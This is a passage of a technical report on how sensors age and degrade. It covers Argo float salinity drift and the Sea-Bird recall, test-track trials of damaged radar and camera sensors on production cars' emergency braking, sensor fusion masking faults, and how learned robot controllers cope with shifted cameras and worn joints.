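A hot processor can take longer to process images. If a car's software normally takes 50 milliseconds per image but takes 80 when the processor is hot, a car travelling at 15 metres a second moves another 45 centimetres before the result is ready. Software that reads the time stamp on each image can allow for this, but software that assumes a fixed delay can't, and may also have to skip images.

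Most clocks in autonomous systems count the vibrations of a quartz crystal. An ordinary crystal's rate is off by perhaps 20 parts per million, and ageing changes it by a few parts per million a year. If one sensor's clock runs 20 parts per million faster than the main computer's, the two differ by 72 milliseconds after an hour. If the machine is moving at 15 metres a second, that difference puts a reading about a metre out of place.

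Cold adds to the error. The small crystals used in watches and many real-time clocks run slow by about 0.035 parts per million times the square of the temperature difference from 25 °C. At −15 °C, a difference of 40 degrees, the clock loses about 56 parts per million, or a fifth of a second an hour. Satellite time or a synchronisation signal on the machine's own network normally corrects these errors, but they build up if the signal fails. Clock errors can also grow with running time without any wear, as a software rounding error did in a Patriot air-defence battery in 1991.

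### Dust, salt, heat, cold and storage

Dust scratches sensor windows, grinds the surfaces of bearings and gears, and blocks the filters and fins that keep electronics cool. Machines in deserts need more cooling because of the heat, but the dust there reduces it.

A damp film of salt between two contacts conducts a small current, which can shift a sensor's reading. Salt also speeds corrosion, and Stowe and colleagues note that a corroded contact can abruptly cut a sensor's power or communications. Corrosion often first appears as brief dropouts that stop when a technician reseats the connector, so the fault may be recorded as fixed.

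Heat speeds up most chemical ageing. A common rule of thumb is that reaction rates double with every 10°C rise, so seals, batteries and adhesives kept 20°C hotter would age about four times as fast. The rule is crude and doesn't apply to mechanical wear.

Cold thickens grease, so motors draw more current to make the same movement. It also stiffens rubber seals, which may then leak. Swings between hot and cold can do more damage than either alone. As a sealed box cools, the air inside contracts and draws in damp or salty air through a worn seal. The moisture then condenses on the circuit boards or the inside of a lens.

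In storage, batteries age fastest when they are warm and fully charged. Rubber seals take on the shape of the groove that holds them and stop pressing against it, and oil can separate from grease. Sensor biases may change too, so a drone that still has its factory calibration after two years in a crate may no longer be in its tested configuration.

### Argo, a fleet that nobody services

Some of the best long-term evidence on unattended sensors comes from Argo, an international programme of ocean floats. The floats drift with the currents, usually descend to about 2,000 metres and surface every ten days (Thomas, 2025, *Data Quality Matters*). On each trip, a float records a profile of temperature and salinity at different depths. By 2025, the programme had collected three million profiles (Argo Steering Team, 2025).

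Hardly any Argo floats return for maintenance. The French marine institute Ifremer has recovered ten and plans to retrieve 10% of its floats a year, mainly to reduce waste. The rest work until they fail. A float doesn't steer by its salinity reading, so a drifting salinity sensor spoils the data without changing the float's behaviour. This makes Argo useful evidence of how sensors age, but not of how machines act on bad readings. Argo sensors also spend years under pressure in salt water, unlike those on most drones and cars.

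A float measures salinity by drawing seawater through a glass cell with electrodes inside. Saltier water conducts electricity better, so software can calculate salinity from the conductivity, temperature and pressure. The result is roughly the grams of salt per kilogram of seawater, about 35 in most of the ocean. The manufacturer, Sea-Bird Scientific, specifies an initial accuracy of 0.0035, while Argo's target for its data is 0.01.

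The early floats tended to drift fresh, meaning they reported too little salt. Wong, Gilson and Cabanes (2023), in *Argo salinity*, attribute this mostly to contamination at the sea surface, where the first floats spent 6 to 18 hours sending their data by satellite. Fresh drift affected about 28% of profiles in 2001 and 2002. A faster satellite system, introduced in 2005, cut surface time to about 30 minutes, and fresh drift became less common.

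Preventing contamination has side effects. Sea-Bird Scientific's *Long term stability for conductivity and temperature sensors* describes stopping the pump just below the surface to keep oil out of the cell, and using a chemical to poison anything that grows inside. *Accuracy and Long Term Stability Assessment of Inductive Conductivity Cell Measurements*, a study of a rival design, reports that this chemical coats the electrodes for the first few months and then washes off, so its effect on the readings changes over time.

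### The salty drift

From 2015, salinity readings from an unusual number of floats began to drift the other way, becoming too high. The suspected cause was a leak in the seal around the cell's electrical leads. *Response to observed salinity drift in Argo float fleet* (Murphy, 2018), Sea-Bird's first account of the problem, described how seawater could seep between the glass and the urethane that encased it. The water would give the current a second path alongside the one through the cell, so more current would flow and the instrument would report higher conductivity and salinity.

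Sea-Bird had known about bad batches of urethane since the summer of 2014 and added a screening test. Technicians cycled new cells in seawater for up to 30 days at a pressure equivalent to about 40 metres of depth, then checked each dry cell for electrical leakage between its leads. The cells that passed stayed stable for months in further calibration, and the company was confident it had kept the vulnerable ones out of Argo. But Argo floats dive 50 times deeper than the test simulated and stay at sea for years.

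*Argo and Sea level science*, a set of slides from 2023, describes how analysts found the pattern by sorting the sensors by serial number. For each group of 100 serial numbers, they computed the fraction of readings more than 0.01 above the long-term average for the same place. Some groups stood out clearly, with sensors that drifted abruptly within about two years of the floats' launch. The slides report that tests and recovered floats eventually confirmed that a change in the sealing material was the cause.

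Argo (2021) reports that more than half of the sensors in the worst batches had drifted by the end of their second year, a higher share than in the whole fleet. In September 2018, Argo (2018) warned users that about 25% of the profiles then arriving in real time might be biased, many of them from sensors with serial numbers between 6000 and 7100.

Wong and colleagues tallied all profiles up to April 2022. About 10% had a salty drift that analysts could correct, and 4% had a correctable fresh drift. Another 12% could not be corrected because of severe drift or other malfunctions. About 54% showed no identifiable bias, and the remaining 20% had not yet been evaluated. These are shares of profiles, not of sensors, and a float that lasts seven years contributes far more profiles than one that fails in its first year.

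The speed varied widely. Martini and Klinke (2020), in *Update for ADMT-21*, a presentation by Sea-Bird scientists, described three patterns:

| Pattern | Typical course | Can analysts correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | About 0.01 after some 70 profiles, or two years, along a straight line | Yes, if it stays on the line |
| Premature drift | More than 0.1 within 20 to 40 profiles, or 7 to 13 months | Undecided in 2020 |
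| Drift in deep-diving floats | Slightly fresh at first, then rapidly salty, passing 0.05 at about 60 profiles | Probably not |

Sea-Bird's records of more than 20,000 calibrations of moored instruments over 21 years had already shown a slow, persistent drift towards saltier readings, which increased after some manufacturing changes. The temperature sensors on the Argo floats drifted much less. Sea-Bird rechecked 17 of them, some after about six years in the field. Sixteen had stayed within Argo's requirements, and the other had met them for about five years. Two sensors in one instrument can therefore need very different maintenance schedules, even with the same history at sea.

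### The process change and the recall

Sea-Bird changed its manufacturing process on 3 October 2018. The cells most prone to premature drift were made in the six months just before that. A US government ocean laboratory issued the first alert about them only in February 2020, when many were already at sea.

In 2021 Sea-Bird told users not to deploy sensors with serial numbers from 10482 to 11252, or a smaller range of its deep-sea model. Euro-Argo's *A "do not deploy" directive from Sea-Bird* reproduces the notice. The recall could reach only floats still on shore, so Argo's data centres had to monitor those already at sea and flag any readings that drifted.

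By 2025 analysts had listed 220 sensors in the recall range as abrupt drifters, 40 more than at their previous count. That is about 29% of the 771 serial numbers in the range, and the share among sensors that went to sea must be higher. Among 3,045 floats with later serial numbers, only 34 were affected, about 1%. Some of the newer floats had spent less time in the water, which makes their rate look lower. But premature drift appears within about 13 months, and a difference this large is good evidence that the process change reduced it. The comparison is weaker evidence about slow drift.

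Data loss lasted much longer than the production of bad sensors. The share of profiles lost to science peaked at nearly 18% in 2021 and 2022, about three years after the process change, because the bad sensors kept working. Repairs also took time. Britain had five undeployed floats at risk, and Argo (2025) records that four of them were deployed between December 2024 and March 2025 after repair. All four were returning good data, but each had completed only 2 to 11 profiles, too few to rule out a slow drift.

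Batch defects have also affected other parts of the floats. A bad batch of antennas helped push the failure rate of one model to 30% in 2021. On another model, the air bladder that lifts the antenna clear of the water began to fail after about 2020. Engineers searched for the cause for several years before learning that the supplier had changed the coating inside the bladder in 2018. When some pressure sensors were leaking oil, Sea-Bird Scientific (2009) reported that neither it nor the supplier had found a reliable laboratory test to separate the bad sensors from those that would stay stable for more than five years.

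Buying from a second manufacturer spreads the risk without removing it. In 2025 Argo's steering team approved a salinity sensor made by RBR for use throughout the fleet. The same year, according to Argo, RBR asked users to stop deploying its sensors because some were prone to ceramic failure. In a fleet with two suppliers, each defect would at least have affected only some of the sensors.

### Finding drift without touching the sensor

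Analysts can't bring a float back to a laboratory, so they compare its salinity readings with trustworthy measurements made nearby. They start with the deep ocean, where salinity changes little from year to year. They also compare salinity at the same temperature instead of the same depth, because layers of water move up and down, which would create false differences at a fixed depth.

For each profile, software uses reference measurements from the surrounding area to estimate the salinity that the float should have found, with a margin of error. The references come from research ships and from other floats' data that analysts have verified. The software then finds the factor by which it would have to multiply the float's conductivity reading to match the estimate. A single mismatch may only mean that the float crossed an eddy, so the software fits a line, or several joined lines, through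 the factors from many profiles. It applies a statistical penalty to avoid bends that the data don't justify.

PMEL's *Salinity Drift Adjustment Example* shows how salinity drift was corrected on a float launched in the eastern tropical Pacific in late 2001. Over 37 profiles, the float's salinity reading in water at 5.5 °C rose steadily, while the estimate from historical data stayed flat. Because salinity there naturally varies little, the drift was easy to recognise and correct.

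A person makes the final decision. Most corrected data appear 12 to 18 months after the measurement, partly because analysts need a long enough series to recognise a trend. About 90% of the corrections are smaller than 0.03. When the correction needed is larger than about 0.05, the sensor usually shows signs of damage that no correction can undo, and analysts normally mark the data as bad.

Comparing the floats only with each other would miss degradation they share, such as when neighbouring floats have sensors from the same batch and their salinity readings all drift too high. Independent measurements from ships are the main protection against this, but they are sparse. When Wong and colleagues checked the corrected data, they accepted any ship measurement within three degrees and 15 years of a float profile, and still found one for only about 20% of profiles.

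For those matches, the average difference was close to zero, and 64% of the profiles were within 0.01 of the ship data. Analysts had used the same ship data to make the corrections, so the check was not fully independent.

### When the ocean changes too

Natural change can look like sensor drift. Suppose a float's salinity readings rise by 0.01 each year relative to reference data collected a decade ago. The sensor may be drifting, the water may have become saltier, or the float may have moved into a different body of water. All three would make the difference between the float and the references grow slowly, so the statistical fit can't show which one is the cause.

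Analysts use other evidence to distinguish a change in the ocean from a faulty cell. A change in the ocean should also appear on healthy floats nearby and in new ship data, and it often affects some depths more than others. A faulty cell tends to shift the whole profile. These checks work well in the Southern Ocean, where the deep water is uniform, but less well in the western Indian Ocean and the subtropical Atlantic, which have more natural variation or fewer reference measurements.

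Analysts can mistake sensor drift for a real change, which leaves a false trend in the data, or mistake a real change for drift and remove the signal that oceanographers want to measure. Australian analysts who reviewed the floats in their region found that earlier corrections in the Coral Sea had been too large. Small constant offsets are the hardest to detect because they have no trend, and Wong and colleagues suspect that many remain in the data.

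The same ambiguity arises with other machines. If a delivery robot's motors draw more current each month, its gears may be worn, or its customers may be ordering heavier goods. Weighing the loads would show which, much as measurements from a passing research ship do for a float.

### The false rise in ocean salinity

Many researchers use the float data through gridded products, in which a research group has combined the measurements into a regular map of the ocean. In *"Salty Drift" of Argo Floats Affects the Gridded Ocean Salinity Products*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared several of these products and found an unrealistic rise in global mean salinity of up to 0.0013 a year after 2015. The spread between the products tripled from 2015 to 2019, and salinity trends became less certain over more than 60% of the ocean.

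A salinity rise of 0.0013 a year is far too small to notice on one float, but for the top 2,000 metres of the ocean to become saltier at that rate by losing fresh water, they would have to lose about 7.5 centimetres of it every year. Sea level is rising, and melting ice is adding fresh water, which should make the ocean slightly less salty.

Averaging over thousands of floats does not remove the bias, because so many of them share it. As a rough illustration, if a quarter of all profiles read 0.02 too high, the average is 0.005 too high. If that error builds up over four years, the average rises by 0.00125 a year, close to the largest false trend that Liu and colleagues found.

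The error also affected estimates of sea level. Saltier water is denser and takes up less room, so the false rise in salinity implied that salinity alone was lowering the sea by about a millimetre a year (Zhou, 2024). Ponte, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *How salty is the global ocean*, had already found large biases in most salinity estimates since about 2015. They concluded that these biases could explain why the measured rise in sea level no longer matched the sum of its estimated causes.

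Argo had flagged many of the bad readings and published corrections, but these help only if a product's makers apply them and regularly update their copy of the data. Ponte and colleagues found one product without the false rise, a long-running climatology by two Argo scientists, Dean Roemmich and John Gilson. Wong and colleagues attributed the difference to its stricter quality control of the affected floats.

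## What does a car do when its sensors are worn or badly repaired?

A car with automatic emergency braking, unlike an Argo float, acts on its sensors' readings, so a sensor error can change when it brakes or where it steers. The effect depends on the car's margin for error and how its software combines the readings. Most of the evidence from complete cars concerns driver assistance, where a person is still responsible for driving. Stowe and colleagues cite an average vehicle age of 12.1 years in 2021, so many of these sensors will have to keep working after a decade of dirt and repairs.

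### From a weak signal to a late stop

Radar and lidar software reports an object only when the returned signal exceeds a threshold, which designers set high enough to exclude noise. As the window or bumper in front of the sensor deteriorates, returns from distant objects fall below the threshold first, so the car detects those objects later. A weak return may also exceed the threshold in some scans but not others, which causes a further delay if the software waits for several detections in a row before it accepts an object.

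Late detection matters more at high speed. Suppose a car takes half a second to confirm an obstacle and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 30 metres a second (67 mph), it travels 15 metres before braking and 30²/(2 × 7), or 64 metres, while braking. If its sensor detects a stopped car at 100 metres, it has 21 metres to spare. If wear cuts the range to 71 metres, it hits the stopped car at about 11 metres a second. At 25 mph, it can stop within 15 metres, so the lost range makes no difference.

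Sensors can also give the wrong position for an object, which may make the car brake for a vehicle in the next lane or ignore one in its own. In *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, Costello and Xu degraded the sensors of a simulated autonomous aircraft and measured how far its combined track of a threatening aircraft strayed from the true position. Experts then judged how large that error could be with the autonomous aircraft still fit to make a decision that only qualified pilots make today. The limit applies only to that scenario, but the same method would work for a car. Engineers could find the position error at which the car's decisions become unsafe, then work back to the sensor condition that causes it.

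Costello and Xu also describe test flights of a helicopter with an autonomous controller. A safety pilot had to take over at least twice, once because the helicopter was passing dangerously close to trees and once because it was about to fly into them. The problem stopped after the test team added a delay before the helicopter moved, which gave its processors more time to process the sensor data. Wear played no known part, but a processor slowed by clogged cooling would also need more time for this work.

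### When combining sensors hides a fault

Most cars with several sensors combine their readings. This is called sensor fusion, and it can hide most of a fault in one sensor. A common method weights each reading by one over the square of its expected error. Suppose a car is following another at 50 metres, and the expected error in distance is 0.5 metres for the radar and 2 metres for the camera. The weights are 4 and 0.25, so the camera contributes about 6% of the combined estimate. If a tilted mount makes the camera's distance 10 metres too long, the combined distance is only 0.6 metres too long.

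The same method passes on an error in sideways position, which cameras usually measure better than radars do. If the expected errors are 0.2 metres for the camera and 1 metre for the radar, the camera gets 96% of the weight. A camera that has turned by one degree places the other car 0.87 metres to one side, and the combined estimate is off by 0.84 metres. The undamaged radar barely reduces the error, because the weights assume the camera is still as accurate as when it was new.

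Emergency braking is a yes-or-no decision, so the effect of a damaged sensor depends on the rule for combining detections. Suppose a healthy camera detects 99% of stopped cars, a damaged radar detects 50%, and their misses are independent. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the system responds to 99.5% of them. If both must detect the stopped car, which prevents many false alarms, the system responds to only 49.5%.

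*Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a search for simulated crashes in which Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, favoured the wrong sensor when combining sensor outputs. The researchers defined a fusion fault as any case where one sensor's output was closer to the truth than the combined output. Even a good weighted average often meets that definition, so it makes sense that they concentrated on faults that led to a crash. They varied the driving environment, not the sensors' state of repair, so the simulated crashes show that fusion can favour the wrong sensor but not how often wear would cause this.

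Sensor fusion can mask degradation without identifying the faulty sensor, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in their review *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. The car then drives normally but has lost its backup, so a second fault may have a much larger effect than the first.

In 2020, Stowe and colleagues interviewed experts from four carmakers, four suppliers and a repair-industry association. Most said their organisations used some interaction between sensors to deal with degradation, though not for every feature. For at least one organisation, the purpose seemed to be better accuracy rather than protection against wear. Another preferred sensors that work and diagnose themselves independently. The experts also warned that a miscalibrated camera can cause the fusion software to put an object in the wrong place even when the other sensor is working properly.

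### Fusion that a network has learned

In many recent driverless-car systems, a neural network learns from training data how much to rely on each sensor. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, object that nobody can audit these weights. They labelled about 400,000 objects in three public driving datasets according to which sensors had detected them. The camera alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. A damaged camera would therefore make such a system miss a far larger share of cones than of trucks, and a test with only car-sized targets could fail to reveal the problem.

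Scratches and mud usually damage only part of an image. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, argue that existing networks set their weights by the image's content, without accounting for the sensor's physical condition. Errors from one damaged patch then spread through the combined picture and bias the planned path. Ignoring the whole camera would prevent this but also discard the undamaged part of the image, which might contain a traffic light.

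Their network instead estimates the uncertainty *V* of each small cell of the image and multiplies that cell's contribution by

exp(−*ηV*),

where *η* is a constant learned in training. A cell with no uncertainty keeps its full weight, and one for which *ηV* is 2 keeps about 14%. In a driving simulator, cars using this method drove better than the comparison systems when the camera, the lidar or both were damaged. The network learned to recognise damage from simulated examples, so its performance with real scratches could be worse.

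### Damaged sensors on a test track

Stowe and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the most direct public tests of worn and badly repaired car sensors. They first tested the sensors alone, fitting the roof of a car with two cameras, four lidars and four radar units (counted as five because one had separate near and far scans). They analysed data from only one camera. The car drove behind or past a second car, and satellite positioning on both gave their true positions to within about ten centimetres.

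The researchers placed plates with three levels of simulated damage in front of the sensors. For cameras and lidars, they sandblasted clear plastic to imitate scratches and pitting, and used silicone sealant to imitate tree sap. Other plates had a coat of shellac, a tint or a film of vapour from heated plastic. The radar plates had blacktop sealant to imitate road tar, body filler with metal mesh to imitate a poor bumper repair, plain or steel-filled epoxy, or spruce needles.

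Heavy sandblasting cut the number of points the most expensive lidar recorded on the other car, 13 metres away, from 2,050 to 62. If the number falls with the square of distance, the damaged lidar would record about four points at 52 metres, compared with 128 for a clean one. Sealant did less harm, and its effect didn't rise steadily with thickness. A cheaper lidar recorded 495 points without damage, and 428, 454 and 303 with light, medium and heavy sealant.

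Most of the damage hardly changed the camera's maximum range. The main exception was shellac, which at all three severities stopped the camera from detecting the other car in three of the four manoeuvres.

The effect varied by radar model. Body filler with mesh significantly reduced the number of returns within 45 metres on most models, while both kinds of epoxy mainly affected the 77-gigahertz radars. On one 24-gigahertz radar, the heaviest layer of filler produced more detections of the other car than the lighter layers did. The researchers suggest that the heaviest layer blocked weak stray reflections and let through only the strongest, which came from the car. Across the radars, damage changed the strength of the returns more than the measured position.

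Detection was easier in these tests than it would be in traffic. The track had few other objects, and for the lidars and some radars, the researchers used the other car's satellite position to pick out its returns. The same damage could do more harm on a busy street, where software has to find a car without being given its position.

In one of two smaller experiments that dealt more directly with repairs, a replacement bumper from another manufacturer was 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres thicker than the original and lowered the radar's signal-to-noise ratio by one decibel, or about a fifth. Radar range varies with the fourth root of the signal, so this would shorten the range by only about 6%.

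Fitting a camera incorrectly had a worse effect. The team moved a camera from one saloon car to another of similar size. The second car's windscreen had a different slope, which tilted the camera by a few degrees, and the camera's height changed by a few centimetres. Its estimate of a parked car's position was then wrong by several metres, with the largest errors at long distances, and it detected the car later. This is a more severe version of what could happen if a garage replaces a windscreen and doesn't recalibrate the camera. Stowe and colleagues found it unclear whether garages and owners understand that such routine jobs can affect driver assistance.

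### Three production cars

The researchers then fixed the plates to three production cars, each with a forward radar and a windscreen camera. The cars drove at 25 mph towards a stationary soft target that resembled a small car on both radar and camera. The team damaged the radar signal but left the camera clear.

In the first car, six of the 14 damaged-radar conditions disabled both collision warning and emergency braking. These were medium and heavy road tar, light and medium steel-filled epoxy, and the heaviest levels of body filler and spruce needles. The two features always failed together. The team skipped the braking test with the heaviest steel-filled epoxy on this car because the lighter levels had already disabled both. The other two cars warned and braked in all 15 conditions.

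| Car | Radar conditions that disabled warning and braking | Adaptive cruise control | Messages to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 of 14 | Kept working | An error after about three runs with the radar heavily obstructed |
| Second | 0 of 15 | Kept working | None |
| Third | 0 of 15 | Kept working | A system warning, although braking still worked |

All three cars combined radar with a camera, so fusion alone can't explain the difference. Stowe and colleagues suggest that the first car's software may depend more on the strength of the radar return, which the damage affected most. Alternatively, the car may brake only when the radar and camera readings agree. The tests can't show whether either explanation is right, because the researchers had no access to the cars' software.

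Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, worked in every test. The researchers credit sensor fusion and the longer time the software has to detect and track a car it is following. Radar can also pick out a moving car by its speed more easily than a stationary one, which can be hard to distinguish from a sign or bridge. An owner whose cruise control works might therefore conclude that the radar is working properly, even though emergency braking no longer works.

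The lane tests used the first and third cars at 35 mph, this time with damage in front of the camera. In the first car, tint, sealant and shellac greatly reduced detection of both lane lines. The third car did better, but heavy sandblasting and light or medium shellac still caused many errors. More severe damage did not always cause more errors, and thickness is evidently a poor measure of how much a coating distorts an image. Heavy shellac caused fewer errors than the thinner coats, possibly because it contained fewer air bubbles. Medium sealant caused almost no errors, but light and heavy sealant did.

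The results for the first car are hard to interpret because it missed the left lane line about 60% of the time even with a clean camera. That line was dashed and yellow, while the right one was solid and white. Some of the misses blamed on damage would probably have happened anyway. The team also skipped the heavier levels of a coating on this car once a lighter level had stopped all lane detection, so the team could not have seen whether detection improved at those levels.

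### When the cars gave a warning

To see whether the first car could diagnose itself, the researchers covered its radar with the heaviest steel-filled epoxy and repeated the braking test. It took about three runs, or some 15 minutes, for the dashboard to show that the radar functions were unavailable and the car needed a service. Everything worked again after the team removed the cover and restarted the car.

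A car driving at 25 mph would cover about ten kilometres in those 15 minutes. The delay could be shorter in traffic, if the self-monitor depends on how many objects the radar misses. It could be longer if the damage is partial and the radar still detects some objects.

The third car displayed warnings while its emergency braking still worked. An early warning is safer than a late one, but drivers may learn to ignore it if nothing seems wrong. The second car gave no warning and never failed a braking test. It may have tolerated the damage, so the lack of a warning doesn't show that its self-monitor was faulty.

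Several manufacturers told the research team that they disable a feature when a health check finds degraded performance, because the driver is responsible for the car. The first car eventually disabled a feature in this way, but it had already lost emergency braking with no warning to the driver. Emergency braking rarely activates in normal driving, so the owner would have had little chance to notice the loss.

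### How much weight the car tests can bear

Three cars are too few to show how common the first car's problem is, and the researchers often made only one run per condition. If a kind of damage disables braking half the time, a single run has an even chance of missing it. Success in 15 conditions is better evidence, but a car with an 18% chance of failing each one would still pass them all about one time in 20.

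The low test speed makes the successes less informative than the failures. On the advice of a safety committee, the researchers drove at 25 mph, the lowest speed at which the features would activate, although standard tests with a stationary car go up to 50 mph. At 25 mph, a car can lose much of its radar range and still stop in time, but a car that fails to detect a stationary target at that speed is unlikely to do better on a motorway.

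The damage was also artificial. A plate with an even layer of epoxy may block more of the signal than years of ordinary grime, and it doesn't age the electronics or the mount. A ten-year-old car could have several kinds of mild damage at once, but the tests applied only one kind at a time.

Driverless cars usually have more sensors with overlapping views than these cars do, so they should tolerate damage to one sensor better. But they have no driver to brake when the software misses a stopped car.

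### Dirty and misaligned sensors in driverless cars

Most public evidence on driverless-car perception comes from recorded driving data to which researchers have added damage. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used network that merges camera images and lidar points into a view from above. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections.

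Simulated dirt on the cameras cut the score from 35.6 to 20.9 when the software used cameras alone. The same kind of damage cut it only from 68.5 to 65.7 when the software also used lidar. Removing lidar points lowered the combined score to 50.1. The network relies mainly on lidar, so combining the sensors limits the effect of a camera fault but still lets a lidar fault degrade the results, as in the example with fixed weights. A system that relied mainly on cameras could show the reverse.

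Kumar and colleagues removed lidar points at random to imitate fog and rain. A lidar with a worn window would lose distant and dark objects first, which could be more dangerous on a fast road. The team took its dirt patterns from WoodScape, a collection of soiled-camera images. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that the collection has imprecise labels and data leakage, meaning that information from the test images also appears in the training images. Leakage would inflate the scores of software that learns to detect dirt, but it matters little here because Kumar and colleagues used only the shapes of the dirty patches. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds simulated scratches and dirt to the same driving images they used, which would allow a closer test of wear.

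In Kumar and colleagues' results, lidar combined with dirty cameras still scored one point higher than clean lidar alone, which scored 64.7. But *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that combining a good sensor with a corrupted one can be worse than using the good one alone. Sensor failures and calibration drift lowered leading systems' scores by 5 to 16 percentage points on a test of labelling everything in a scene. A new design that gives less weight to unreliable camera data lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, compared with about 5 for an existing system.

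Both findings may be right, because they concern different networks, tasks and kinds of damage. Dirt blurs an image and leaves fewer features for the network to use. A misaligned camera still produces sharp features, but in the wrong places, and nothing in the image marks them as unreliable.

Small misalignments lower average detection scores only modestly. *MambaFusion* (2026) rotated the cameras in recorded data while leaving the lidar in place. At half a degree, which the paper considers realistic for cars in the field, the network kept 96.7% of its normal detection score, or 98.1% with a module that realigns the two sensors' data. At two degrees, the module cut the loss by 52% and raised the score by 6.5 points. These figures imply a loss of roughly 9 to 13 points without the module.

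Average scores give little idea of the effect at long range, because nuScenes, the dataset in that test, counts cars only up to 50 metres away. At that distance, an angular error of half a degree shifts a car's measured position by 44 centimetres. At 200 metres, the shift is 1.7 metres, enough to place a stopped lorry in the wrong lane. *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (Xia, Fadadu and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Aurora, also reports that even a small angular shift can significantly degrade perception, especially at long range. A loaded lorry needs a long distance to stop, so it depends on long-range perception, where misalignment does most harm.

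Sensors can also agree with each other and still be misaligned with the car. *FlowCalib* (2026) distinguishes calibration between sensors, which mainly affects detection and fusion, from calibration between a sensor and the vehicle, which affects where the car places objects and how it plans its path. Suppose a camera and a lidar share a roof bracket, and a knock in a car wash turns it by one degree. Their data still match, so fusion works normally and comparing them doesn't reveal the misalignment. But the car places a cyclist 50 metres ahead almost 90 centimetres to the side of their true position, and may plan to pass much too close.

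## How do robots with learned controllers respond to shifted cameras and worn joints?

Most driving software estimates where objects are before planning a movement, so engineers can measure how far wear has shifted those estimates. Many newer robots instead use a learned controller (also called a policy), a neural network that turns camera images and joint readings directly into motor commands. These robots may have no position estimate to check, so the effects of wear are often visible only in how they move.

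### How training ties a controller to its hardware

Engineers train these controllers in two main ways. In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through a task, often 50 to 100 times, and the network learns to reproduce the person's commands. In reinforcement learning, the network tries movements, usually in simulation, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either way, the training data cover only certain hardware. If the camera never moved during training, the network can treat "left in the image" and "left of the robot" as the same thing. Friction, motor strength and delay also stay constant during training unless engineers vary them.

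*Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how small shifts of the camera or base can make a robot arm watched by a tripod-mounted camera miss its target. The network controlling the arm learns to act with the camera in one fixed position relative to the robot's base. Turning the camera by five degrees moves the target by 21 pixels in a 256-pixel-wide image, so the robot reaches for the wrong place. Moving the base by five centimetres barely changes the image, but the robot still misses because it measures its movements from the base.

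The network also learns how the training arm's motors respond to commands. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPACE* that an arm often moves less than commanded, so the command has to be larger than the desired motion. In a hypothetical example, if the training arm moves 9 millimetres for every 10 commanded, the network learns to command 10 when 9 are needed. On an arm with stiffer joints that moves only 8, the hand falls a millimetre short at every step, or four centimetres over 40 steps if nothing corrects the error.

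A robot with a learned controller can often correct for a shifted camera or a worn joint, because each new image shows where its hand really is. When Li and colleagues fed a simulated robot a false heading for its base, an error of up to four degrees hardly changed the success rate of a standard policy. Errors are harder to correct when they lead to a situation missing from the training data. A hand that arrives two centimetres to the side may tip a cup over. If no demonstrator ever tipped the cup, the network has no example of what to do next, and its next commands can make matters worse. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that lost its grip on a bottle and carried on with the next movement empty-handed after the bottle fell over.

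A small increase in the error rate at each step can greatly reduce the share of long tasks a robot completes. If a task has 100 steps and the robot has a 0.1% chance of entering a situation it can't recover from at each step, it completes about 90% of its tasks. If a bent camera mount raises that chance to 1%, it completes about 37%.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements. The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and changed one of seven factors at a time, including the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose and the lighting. The models' average success rate fell from 91% to 28% when the camera's viewpoint changed and to 31% when the starting pose changed. The table gives results for five of the models.

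| Model | Unchanged (%) | Camera (%) | Starting pose (%) | Lighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 |

Many of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are far larger than wear would cause. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. Only the camera tests that rotated it in place, by 2 to 10 degrees, resemble the effect of a knocked bracket. Changing the arm's starting pose doesn't simulate wear, because the arm still reports its joint angles correctly. That test is better evidence of how a controller copes with unfamiliar situations, whatever caused them.

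A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal with viewpoint changes. Three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials with the main camera's image blacked out. But the viewpoint test left the wrist camera undisturbed, and on a real robot that camera is the one most likely to hit things. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) calls an undisturbed wrist view a shortcut and hides it during training and testing.

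Worn robots usually have several things wrong at once. When Fei and colleagues combined changes in pairs, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than it would have if the two effects had been independent.

### Later models

Models released in 2026 perform much better from a changed starting pose. The best success rate in the original benchmark was 46.2%, while *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for a model that also learns to predict how the scene will change. That model's success rate after camera changes was only 60.9%, about 15 points behind the best competitor. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another recent model on all 10,030 variants without extra training. The model succeeded in 80% overall, but in only 66% of those with a changed camera and 61% of those with a changed starting pose. The success rate of a third model, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), fell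 to 9.8% when the camera moved.

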